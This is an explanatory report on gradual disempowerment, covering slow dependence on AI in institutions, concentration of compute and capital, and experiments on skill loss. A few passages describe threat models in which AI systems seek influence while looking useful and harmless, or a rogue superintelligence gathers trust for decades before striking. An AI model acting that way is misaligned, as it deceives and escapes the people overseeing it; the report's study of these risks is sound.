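# Governing the slow build-up of AI-related influence and dependence

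## What builds up slowly, and why institutions miss it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can change who holds power without any sudden event. Companies, public offices and private people hand tasks to AI systems one at a time, usually because the systems are faster or cheaper. Over the years, the people who did those tasks retire or move on, and nobody new learns the work. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance ask whether these steps could add up to a loss of human control over economies and states, and what institutions could do about it while it is still easy to act. The field is young, and its founding texts are mostly arguments and scenarios with little measurement.

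A hypothetical tax office shows how this might happen. In year one, the office buys software to sort incoming letters. By year three, the software drafts the replies, and officials read and sign them. By year five, it also picks which returns to audit, and it finds more unpaid tax than the inspectors did, which pleases the finance ministry. In year seven, a group of senior inspectors retires. The office does not replace them, and its training school, down to four students, closes. In year ten, parliament passes a set of deductions too intricate for human staff to apply to millions of returns. No one objects, because the software can apply them. In year twelve, the office switches off its old case-handling system to save the licence fee. In year fifteen, the supplier doubles its price, and the two other firms that sell similar software charge about the same. The director asks what it would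 cost to go back to the old way of working and learns that no one in the office can still assess a company's return without the software.

Each of those decisions was sensible at the time, and nobody decided that the office should be unable to work without AI. The closing of the training school is an example of what *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls anticipatory disinvestment. People who expect machines to take over a task stop paying to develop human skill at it, and so bring the takeover forward. Evidence from real workplaces covers only the early part of this process. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an April 2026 report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology working group that studied more than 20 companies. Workers there supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less,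 but the group found no consistent pattern in how this changed the skills their jobs required.

### Influence, reliance, dependence and concentration

AI-related influence is the power to shape what happens in an economy, a state or a culture, when that power comes from owning, running or being an AI system. It includes much more than persuasion. In the 2019 online discussion of his essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano counted control of the military as a central example, though he conceded that most readers don't think of armies when they see the word "influence".

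Reliance is regular use of AI for a task that people could still do acceptably without it. Dependence means that withdrawing AI would cause a large loss, because the skills, staff or systems that could replace it have gone. The tax office relied on AI in year three and depended on it by year twelve. A count of the letters and returns passing through the software would have shown steady growth but not when reliance turned into dependence, because that change happened in the training school and the staff list.

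Concentration is the share of a resource that its few largest holders own. It can exist without dependence, as when an office buys a product from a near-monopolist but could stop using it next week. An office can also depend heavily on AI while forty suppliers compete for its business. The supplier in the invented example could double its price because the office could not go back to working without AI and had almost nobody else to buy from.

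### Who holds the influence

Companies, states and AI systems themselves can all hold influence of this kind, and they come by it differently.

A company rarely needs to give orders to influence what others do. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, borrows the political economist Susan Strange's notion of structural power, the capacity to set the framework within which others act. Herrera argues that in AI this capacity comes from controlling finance, infrastructure, cloud platforms and technical standards, as well as from owning models or data. The supplier in the example had this kind of power because it set the price and wrote the software that every tax return passed through, though it never told the tax office what to do.

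States gain influence partly by needing their citizens less. Governments have always needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need gives a population leverage even where elections are weak or absent. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials can delay carrying one out. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies and runs its offices and security forces on software has less to fear from either. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and can be less responsive to its citizens.

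Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems can gain influence without wanting it. In their account, power effectively passes to the systems once their decisions become too fast, too numerous and too complex for people to oversee. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems and not caused by any single agent or event. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano adds that training might produce systems that do seek influence. Early on, such systems would gain most by being useful and looking harmless, so an outside observer would have trouble telling them from systems that don't seek influence.

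Because influence can move between these holders, a measure against one may strengthen another. A tax on AI revenue, for instance, would take money from the companies. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such a tax as a remedy, as EconoTimes notes, but they also warn that a state living mainly off AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. A modest tax would probably do more good than harm in this respect, but one that replaced income tax altogether might not. Similarly, if the finance ministry in the example bought out the supplier and ran the software itself, influence would move from a company to a ministry, and the office would still have no inspectors.

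Technical safety work has the same difficulty. Making AI systems obey their owners more reliably reduces the systems' own influence and increases their owners' influence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats this as an early danger, because people who already have power could use AI of intermediate ability to entrench complete control over a country or an AI company, and could probably do so before any AI system could take over by itself. They would then also control the stronger systems that came later, so nobody else could use those systems to restore the balance.

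### How the idea developed

The worry about slow loss is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "whimpers" for slow ways humanity could lose its potential, though his main example was evolution eroding human values, not dependence on AI. Christiano applied the idea to AI in March 2019 in *What failure looks like*, which describes machines pursuing whatever institutions can measure, such as profit or reported crime, until human intentions no longer steer society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms add up and weaken society until a shock breaks it. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues supplied the term that has stuck, gradual disempowerment, for a loss of human influence over society through many small steps, without any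 AI needing to seize power. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reintroduced hostile intent in 2025, arguing in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that an AI could gather resources and trust for decades before acting openly. General readers had already seen a version of the idea in Vox, where Dylan Matthews covered Christiano's essay in an article that Christiano thought partly mistaken. More coverage came in October 2026, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* on the 19th, and EconoTimes and Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, followed within a day.

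Christiano and Yampolskiy mean different things by "slow". Replying to critics of the essay, Christiano wrote that he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before a period of extremely fast technological change, so the time in which people lose control could look quite brief to an onlooker. In his story, "slow" describes the lack of a visible break more than the number of years, whereas Yampolskiy means decades.

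No one knows how likely any of this is. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes its authors as "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are. One objection it lists is that AI systems that are not scheming against people may never cause a catastrophe.

### Why slow change goes unnoticed

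Governments are fairly good at responding to events such as a bridge collapse, which leads to an inquiry. At the tax office, there is nothing for an inquiry to investigate until year fifteen. Christiano expects the same of whole societies, where there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". He suspects that societies won't take expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, some failure bad enough to frighten people but small enough to survive. Good day-to-day management makes such a warning less likely, since staff who promptly fix every small failure may never see a medium-sized one.

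Scholars of catastrophe have also overlooked slow build-up. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who held that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". That definition rules out slow catastrophes from the start. In 2002, Bostrom described a "good-story bias", by which people judge a future plausible when it resembles films and novels they know. This bias could lead them to overlook undramatic events, such as a training school closing for lack of students.

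The baseline for judging change also shifts. The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly observed in 1995 that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal, and so underrated the total decline. Similarly, a clerk who joins the tax office in year nine has never met an inspector who worked without software and does not miss one. To show how far the economy still depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues cite the fact that labour has taken around 60 per cent of US national output for over a century. Nobody alive has watched an advanced economy function without needing its population, so nobody knows from experience what that need has been protecting. The usual measures might not reveal a loss of human influence, because output could grow and crime could fall while it happened. Christiano points out that machines can learn to optimise for looking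 prosperous.

Institutions also miss the build-up because the savings from adopting AI arrive before the costs. The first organisations to adopt it experience success rather than a loss of power, as 80,000 Hours puts it, and their rivals copy them. The savings from closing the training school appear in the next budget, while the cost arrives eight years later and is spread across all taxpayers. By then the minister who approved the closure, who had a four-year term, has left. No ministry is responsible for society as a whole, so it is not obvious whose job it would have been to object. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS News that people feel powerless about gradual disempowerment because it demands "a whole-of-society approach".

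Some researchers doubt that societies would fail to notice and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only feedback that makes matters worse and none that counteracts it. Customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail, even if its finances are sound. In the same way, people who expect disempowerment could start political conflict well before it happens. Jedlička therefore expects reversals and sudden breaks rather than the scenarios' smooth decline. The researcher Carl Shulman made a related point in reply to Christiano. He argued that people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, so partial disempowerment should soon end in either recovery or complete disempowerment.

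Kulveit and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They grant that people may notice, but argue that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profit on changing policy and public opinion. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform, most of them badly aimed. Jedlička seems right that societies will notice something, and the news coverage of October 2026 is a small example. Whether they will notice the right thing is less clear. Everyone at the tax office could have read those articles and still closed the school, because someone can be uneasy about AI in general without knowing which purchase to refuse.

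### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

The tax office fits this pattern exactly. In year three, a little money would have secured the training school for good, but nobody could have proved that the office would need it, and a cautious official who demanded the money would have seemed unreasonable. In year fifteen, the director has the proof, but the remedy is a decade of recruiting and teaching, plus a simpler tax code. Herrera describes the same change in general terms, arguing that AI turns from a tool into infrastructure when other organisations arrange their work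 around it, when access to it decides who can take part, and when replacing it would cause serious disruption. Rules introduced only after that point can change little, so Herrera wants governments to look for problems and correct them before such dependencies become fixed. His framework is conceptual and he has not tested it against data. Bostrom went further on whimpers, suggesting that the only feasible way to avoid one may be to keep the process from starting.

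AI probably makes both halves of the dilemma worse. Its effects are harder to know early, because the same system affects workplaces differently and findings about last year's software may barely apply to this year's. Changing course later is also harder, because the human skills needed to stop using AI disappear, whereas a factory that wants to abandon a new machine can usually still hire people who remember the old one.

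One objection that 80,000 Hours lists is that advanced AI might itself help people get out of this situation. Whether it does depends partly on which capabilities arrive first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example that AI able to disrupt a society's collective reasoning may well appear before AI that can competently help govern that society.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can later correct, and to keep corrections easy and inexpensive. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. The tax office might have followed his advice by keeping thirty inspectors to assess a sample of returns by hand every year. In most years they would have found nothing the software had missed, and in every budget round someone would have made a reasonable proposal to let them go.

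## Concentration of chips, data centres and capital

The supplier in the hypothetical tax office almost certainly rents the computers its software runs on, and only a handful of companies own such computers in large numbers. Outsiders can count these holdings better than any other part of the slow build-up, because chips are expensive and publicly traded companies have to report what they spend.

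### What a share measures

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. A claim that a few firms hold most of it may be about the stock, which is everything that exists on a given day, or the flow, which is what chip makers add in a quarter or a year. A company that bought early can own much of the stock long after its rivals have begun to buy most of the new chips.

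The stock of AI computing capacity and the flow of new capacity also grow at different rates. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the flow has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The long-run figure for the stock still reflects the 2023 surge. If the flow keeps growing at its present rate, growth in the stock will eventually slow to match it.

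Different organisations can own, control and use the same chips. When a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer, it still owns them, the developer uses them, and the contract determines who controls them.

The combined share of the largest few holders does not show how their individual shares compare, so competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds the squares of each firm's percentage share. Suppose five firms sell tax software, with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of the market. The squares are 900, 625, 400, 225 and 100, so the index is 2,250. It would be 2,000 if the five firms had equal shares and 4,000 if one had 60 per cent and the others had 10 per cent each, although their combined share is 100 per cent in every case. If the two smallest firms in the first market merged, the index would rise by 300. A monopoly scores 10,000, and under the merger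 guidelines that US authorities issued in 2023, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that five hyperscalers (companies with very large fleets of data centres) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Everyone else's share fell, but their compute still grew about sixfold over those seven quarters if the total grew at Emberson's rate.

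Google alone held about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its chips had as much computing power as five million Nvidia H100s. TPUs, the chips Google designs for itself, provided the equivalent of almost four million of those H100s.

Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates ownership mostly from financial data. It first estimates how many chips each maker has sold, using the maker's revenue and analysts' figures for prices. To divide Nvidia's chips among buyers, it starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch then uses analysts' estimates to split that half between companies, and checks the split against what each company spent on buildings and equipment. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those two companies.

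The result is uncertain by several percentage points. Epoch AI had little evidence on Oracle before 2025, and for 2025 it reused 2024 estimates of who buys AMD's chips. It counts a chip when the maker books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches the chip on, and it attributes some data centres to one company although outside investors own part of them. The H100 unit compares chips by their specified peak speeds and ignores differences in memory and software. In another summary of the ownership data, Epoch AI puts the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent, which is a lower level but a similar rise.

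Squaring and adding Epoch's shares gives an index of roughly 1,200 to 1,500 for the ownership of compute, if the owners outside the five are all small. That is below the American threshold, even though the five together own 71 per cent.

The ownership estimate stops in December 2025, and newer sales figures do not show whether the share has risen or fallen since. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products and all other customers bought $47.5 billion, or 44 per cent of the total, according to Tunguz (2026) in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. If Nvidia were the only maker, a split like this would lower the five firms' share of the stock. But shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

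### Who uses them

Some of the best-known AI developers own almost none of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The figures are in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Cloud companies |
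| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 | SpaceX |

The intervals are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time, and it gave the figures in gigawatts of electrical power. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at the time at around 16 million, so the five developers would have had a little under 40 per cent. The rest was used by smaller developers and for work such as choosing which advertisements and social media posts to show.

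How much computing power an AI developer controls is harder to estimate than how much it uses. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own machines and sell access to the models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that the developer may be unable to move those machines to other work, such as research. Rivals also rent from one another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

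A government that wants to know who could cut off a service should count by owner, while one concerned about how the models behave should count by developer. OpenAI is near the top of the count by developer but barely appears in the count by owner.

### Capital

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) finds that a similar total is nearly triple the figure from two years earlier. These totals cover more than AI hardware, since Amazon, the largest spender, also builds warehouses.

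Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5 per cent of national output in the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3 per cent.

Spending on this scale keeps out most newcomers, but not all. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. It rented computing capacity with money from investors and customers, so its growth also brought business to the companies that already owned data centres.

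### Why a rising share must bend

A group of companies whose compute grows slightly faster than the world total can greatly increase its share within a few years. If a group holds 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruples its holding every year while the world total triples, its share is multiplied by 4/3 each year. The share doubles when (4/3)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(4/3), or about 2.4 years. After five years the group would hold 84 per cent.

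In a May 2026 article, Epoch uses these growth rates to illustrate what could happen to OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of working compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year, and the global stock tripled in 2025. Epoch calls the illustration naïve and says there is too little data to establish a stable trend.

The trend cannot last, because the group's share would pass 100 per cent in the sixth year. Compute outside the group could grow 2.75-fold in the first year but only 28 per cent in the fifth, and in the sixth everyone else would have to give up chips they already have. Well before then, the group's growth has to slow towards that of the world total, unless the world total grows faster.

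Epoch doubts that growth in total compute can speed up enough. Companies were already on course to spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and this took most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. Once the leading developers could take no more compute from others, fourfold growth in their compute would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

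Slower growth in the group's share would not make ownership dispersed again. The share could level off at 30 per cent or at 80, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect one over the other. The analyst Dylan Patel expects a high figure. He forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He reasons that the two companies would be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and that, because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, that half would soon provide more compute than everything installed earlier.

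The hyperscalers' share of ownership has changed much more slowly. It rose from 63 to 71 per cent in seven quarters, so their compute grew only about 7 per cent a year faster than the world's. Most of the rapid changes in share are among companies that rent compute.

### Layers and chokepoints

A company that sells an AI service depends on a long chain of suppliers. Some firms design chips, others make them, and others build the machines used to make them. Memory makers supply a separate component. Cloud companies install the finished chips and rent them to developers, who use them to build models.

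Concentration varies widely between layers. Epoch estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nvidia's share of roughly 65 per cent contributes over 4,200 points to the index, and Google's TPUs add about 400. The same stock of chips is therefore more than three times as concentrated by designer as by owner.

MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* attributes 90 per cent of advanced chip manufacturing to the Taiwanese company TSMC. It lists ASML of the Netherlands as the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The map is dated, so its percentages are best read as approximate. It projects an AI chip market of a little over $150 billion by 2027, but Nvidia now sells more than that in two quarters.

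A chokepoint is a supplier or place that many others need and cannot quickly replace. A supplier with a large market share isn't a chokepoint if its customers can go elsewhere. Google has shown with its TPUs that a sufficiently rich company can do much of its work without Nvidia. TSMC is a tighter chokepoint, because it makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. A government that wanted to designate critical suppliers would have to examine every layer of the supply chain, and most of the companies it found would probably be little known.

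The chokepoints in chip production also change over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that the supply of processors did not limit AI chip production in 2025. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit, and in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. High-bandwidth memory is now the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, because US export controls restrict its supply. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output of compute would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

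### The gap between countries

About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap looks wider when measured by ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. That figure excludes chips smuggled in despite export controls, for which Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8 per cent. Neither the 5 per cent nor the 8 per cent figure includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

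In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate the number of AI chips at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They excluded one of the campus's three zones because its roofs had too few cooling towers for AI servers. In the other two, they used the number and size of the cooling units on four buildings to estimate how much power the machines inside could draw. Blurred fan blades and a plume of vapour suggested which buildings were running. From Huawei's chip sales at the time, they inferred that the site held about 105,000 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model.

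The Huawei Horinger data centre has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

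Comparing the biggest sites can mislead, since a country could spread its chips over many smaller ones. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 60 or so largest sites, three of them Chinese, account for only about 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. Production figures avoid this problem and also show the US ahead of China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much compute as Huawei.

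Chinese and American models differ much less in capability than the two countries do in hardware. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. China has stayed this close with a tenth of the compute, so any measure of national influence based on chip counts should allow for the smaller gap in capability.

### Evidence on the other side

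Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence against steady concentration. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. If a tax office's AI supplier doubled its price, a competitor could build on a free model about as good as the best closed model of four months earlier.

The lag of open models varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have already seen. The gap is not closing, since Epoch's average in October 2025 was about three months. A lag of less than a year is still short compared with the fifteen years in the tax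 office's story. It matters most where being first is decisive, as it can be in finding security flaws.

A free model still needs hardware to run on, but falling costs make this easier to obtain. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card had matched the abilities of leading models within a year or less. Chips are also improving at running models by more than their raw speed suggests. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compares that figure with 2.6-fold growth in raw compute. A small holder of chips can therefore do more each year with the same share of compute. The leaders benefit from the same improvements, so they keep their advantage in the newest abilities even as last year's come within everyone's reach.

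New entrants and custom chips are weaker evidence. Tunguz counts neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, among the buyers of that 44 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales. But he says they need Nvidia's financial backing and that Nvidia has been tightening its terms. Custom chips have made Nvidia less dominant in chip design, but they are the reason Google owns more compute than anyone else.

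### Five strong rivals

Suppose five companies with equal market shares supplied all of a country's AI, undercut each other's prices, and lost customers to one another every year. Buyers would have little to complain about, even though the market would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and count as highly concentrated under the US merger guidelines. The five companies might still have too much political influence.

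Competition between AI companies may limit their influence over government, partly because rivals often want different laws. A company that gives its models away will oppose strict rules on open weights, while one that sells only access to closed models may welcome them. A minister who receives conflicting submissions can choose between them. Government departments can also spread their contracts across several suppliers, so that no single one can threaten to withdraw.

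But the five also want some of the same things, such as cheap electricity, quick planning permission and limited liability for what their models do. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise for common aims more easily than large ones, because each member gains enough to make the effort worthwhile. By that reasoning, five companies can agree on a position far more easily than thousands of small customers can. If the companies also rent data centres from one another, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, each has a reason to oppose rules that would ruin the others.

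The size of the industry also matters, and the index does not measure it. Five equal makers of garden furniture would score 2,000 too, but they would not worry a finance minister. When investment in computers and data centres reaches 2.5 per cent of national output, a government may hold back from a measure because it fears that the companies would build less, even if none of them has asked it to. This is close to what Herrera means by structural power, and breaking the five companies into ten would not remove it if the ten together went on investing as much.

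Concentration among five strong rivals can matter politically, though far more on some questions than on others. Epoch's data cover chips and money, not how often the companies get their way. To measure that, someone would have to go through government decisions one by one, recording what each company asked for and what the government did. Such a review would probably find that the five cancelled out each other's influence on a rule about open-weight models, but all supported a new power line to a data centre.

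## Dependence on AI and how to measure it

Whether an organisation could go back to working without AI depends on what its staff can still do when the AI is off. Chip counts and market shares do not measure this. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI performs, what remains?*, a review of research on AI and human skill, that organisations rarely record what their staff can do without AI.

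### The withdrawal test

The most direct way to measure an organisation's dependence on AI is to switch the AI off and see how far performance falls below its level before adoption, and how long it takes to recover. If P₀ is performance before adoption and P₂ is performance just after withdrawal, the loss is (P₀ − P₂)/P₀. A small loss that disappears within days or weeks is a sign of reliance, whereas a large loss that lasts for years is dependence.

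The earlier level, P₀, matters because performance with AI, P₁, is usually higher. A carpenter who loses a power saw gets slower without having forgotten any carpentry, so the fall from P₁ mostly measures how useful the tool was. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, likewise separates performance with AI from the same user's later performance alone. Performance with AI is a poor guide to later performance without it. In a logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they later did on their own.

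Use is easy to count, since suppliers log every request, but a log does not show what the user could have done instead. Trust does not show this either. A clerk who distrusts the software and checks every letter it drafts may still be unable to assess a return when it fails, while a colleague may trust it blindly with work that either of them could do unaided. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes trust, which is a state of mind, from overreliance, which is behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer.

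Suppose the hypothetical tax office ran the test twice. Before it bought any software, 300 inspectors each assessed four company returns a week.

| | Year six | Year fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Returns a week before adoption | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Returns a week with the software | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| Returns in the first week without it | 1,080 | 0 |
| Loss against the old level | 10% | 100% |
| Time to regain the old level | 3 weeks | 9 years |

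In year six, output falls by 420 returns, or 28 per cent, when the software is switched off. The software's own contribution accounts for 300 of these. The other 120 are lost because the inspectors are worse at the work than they used to be, but only by 10 per cent, and three weeks of practice restores their skill.

In year fifteen nobody can assess a return, so the office has to reopen its training school. If the school takes 50 students a year and training lasts four years, the first 50 inspectors start work at the beginning of the school's fifth year and the last 50 at the beginning of its tenth. By then, at 50 working weeks a year, the office has assessed 390,000 fewer returns than it would have at its old pace, a shortfall of six and a half years' work. It can again assess 1,200 returns a week, but people have come to expect 3,000.

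The test gets harder to run as the likely result gets worse. In year six the office could go without software for a quiet month. In year fifteen no minister would allow even a week without it, so the office would have to try the test on one small team or wait for an accident.

Dependence is sometimes reasonable, as it is when hospitals depend on electricity. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a similar argument about calculators, which are very reliable and replace one narrow skill. They think language models differ because the models still make mistakes in many subjects, and the skills that people may lose, such as critical reasoning, are the ones they need to catch those mistakes. Dependence can also be expensive even when the supply never fails, as it was for the tax office when its supplier raised the price.

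### Taking AI away from people

A pupil who is still learning fractions has no earlier skill level to use as a baseline, so experimenters usually compare people who have just lost access to AI with similar people who never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and some participants had an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant already had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these problems and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent solved and 11 per cent skipped among those who had worked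 without it.

That gap is probably an overestimate, because the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that bar by copying. To fix this, they screened everyone beforehand in the second trial. The gap shrank to six percentage points, 71 per cent against 77, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third trial, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76 per cent against 89.

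These effects appeared after only ten to fifteen minutes of use, and a gap that opens so quickly may not reflect lost skill. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, and some may have resented losing the assistant. Riva and colleagues also suggest motivation, or adjustment to the changed conditions, as an explanation. Liu and colleagues did not retest anyone later, so they can't say how long the gap lasted.

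How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second trial, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. The answer and hint groups had done equally well on the screening problems, but those problems were easy. People also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated.

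A school trial avoided that problem by assigning the type of help at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, worked with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. After a normal lesson, some pupils practised with books and notes, some with a standard GPT-4 chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints but not the solution. All of them then sat an exam on similar problems without laptops or books.

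Pupils with the standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the book group during practice but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the guided tutor scored 127 per cent higher during practice, but their exam scores were statistically the same as the book group's. The guided tutor therefore prevented most or all of the harm to exam performance.

Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, reports that the standard chatbot gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time, while the researchers had supplied the tutor chatbot with correct solutions. Some of the harm may have come from pupils copying wrong answers, which a current model would rarely give to school mathematics. But errors can't explain all of it, because Liu and colleagues found a loss with an assistant that had the correct solutions. Dolan also reports that pupils with the standard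 chatbot thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Asking users whether they are losing skills is therefore not a good substitute for the withdrawal test.

Adults learning a trade can show the same pattern. In a randomised trial at the AI company Anthropic, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without one. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports that the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Developers who supervise AI need that skill more than most other skills.

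### People who keep what they learned

Other trials found that people who used AI learned more. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use any AI tool they liked. Those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent, on a test taken straight afterwards without AI. A week later they still led by 3.9 points. They also wrote better essays that week, again without AI.

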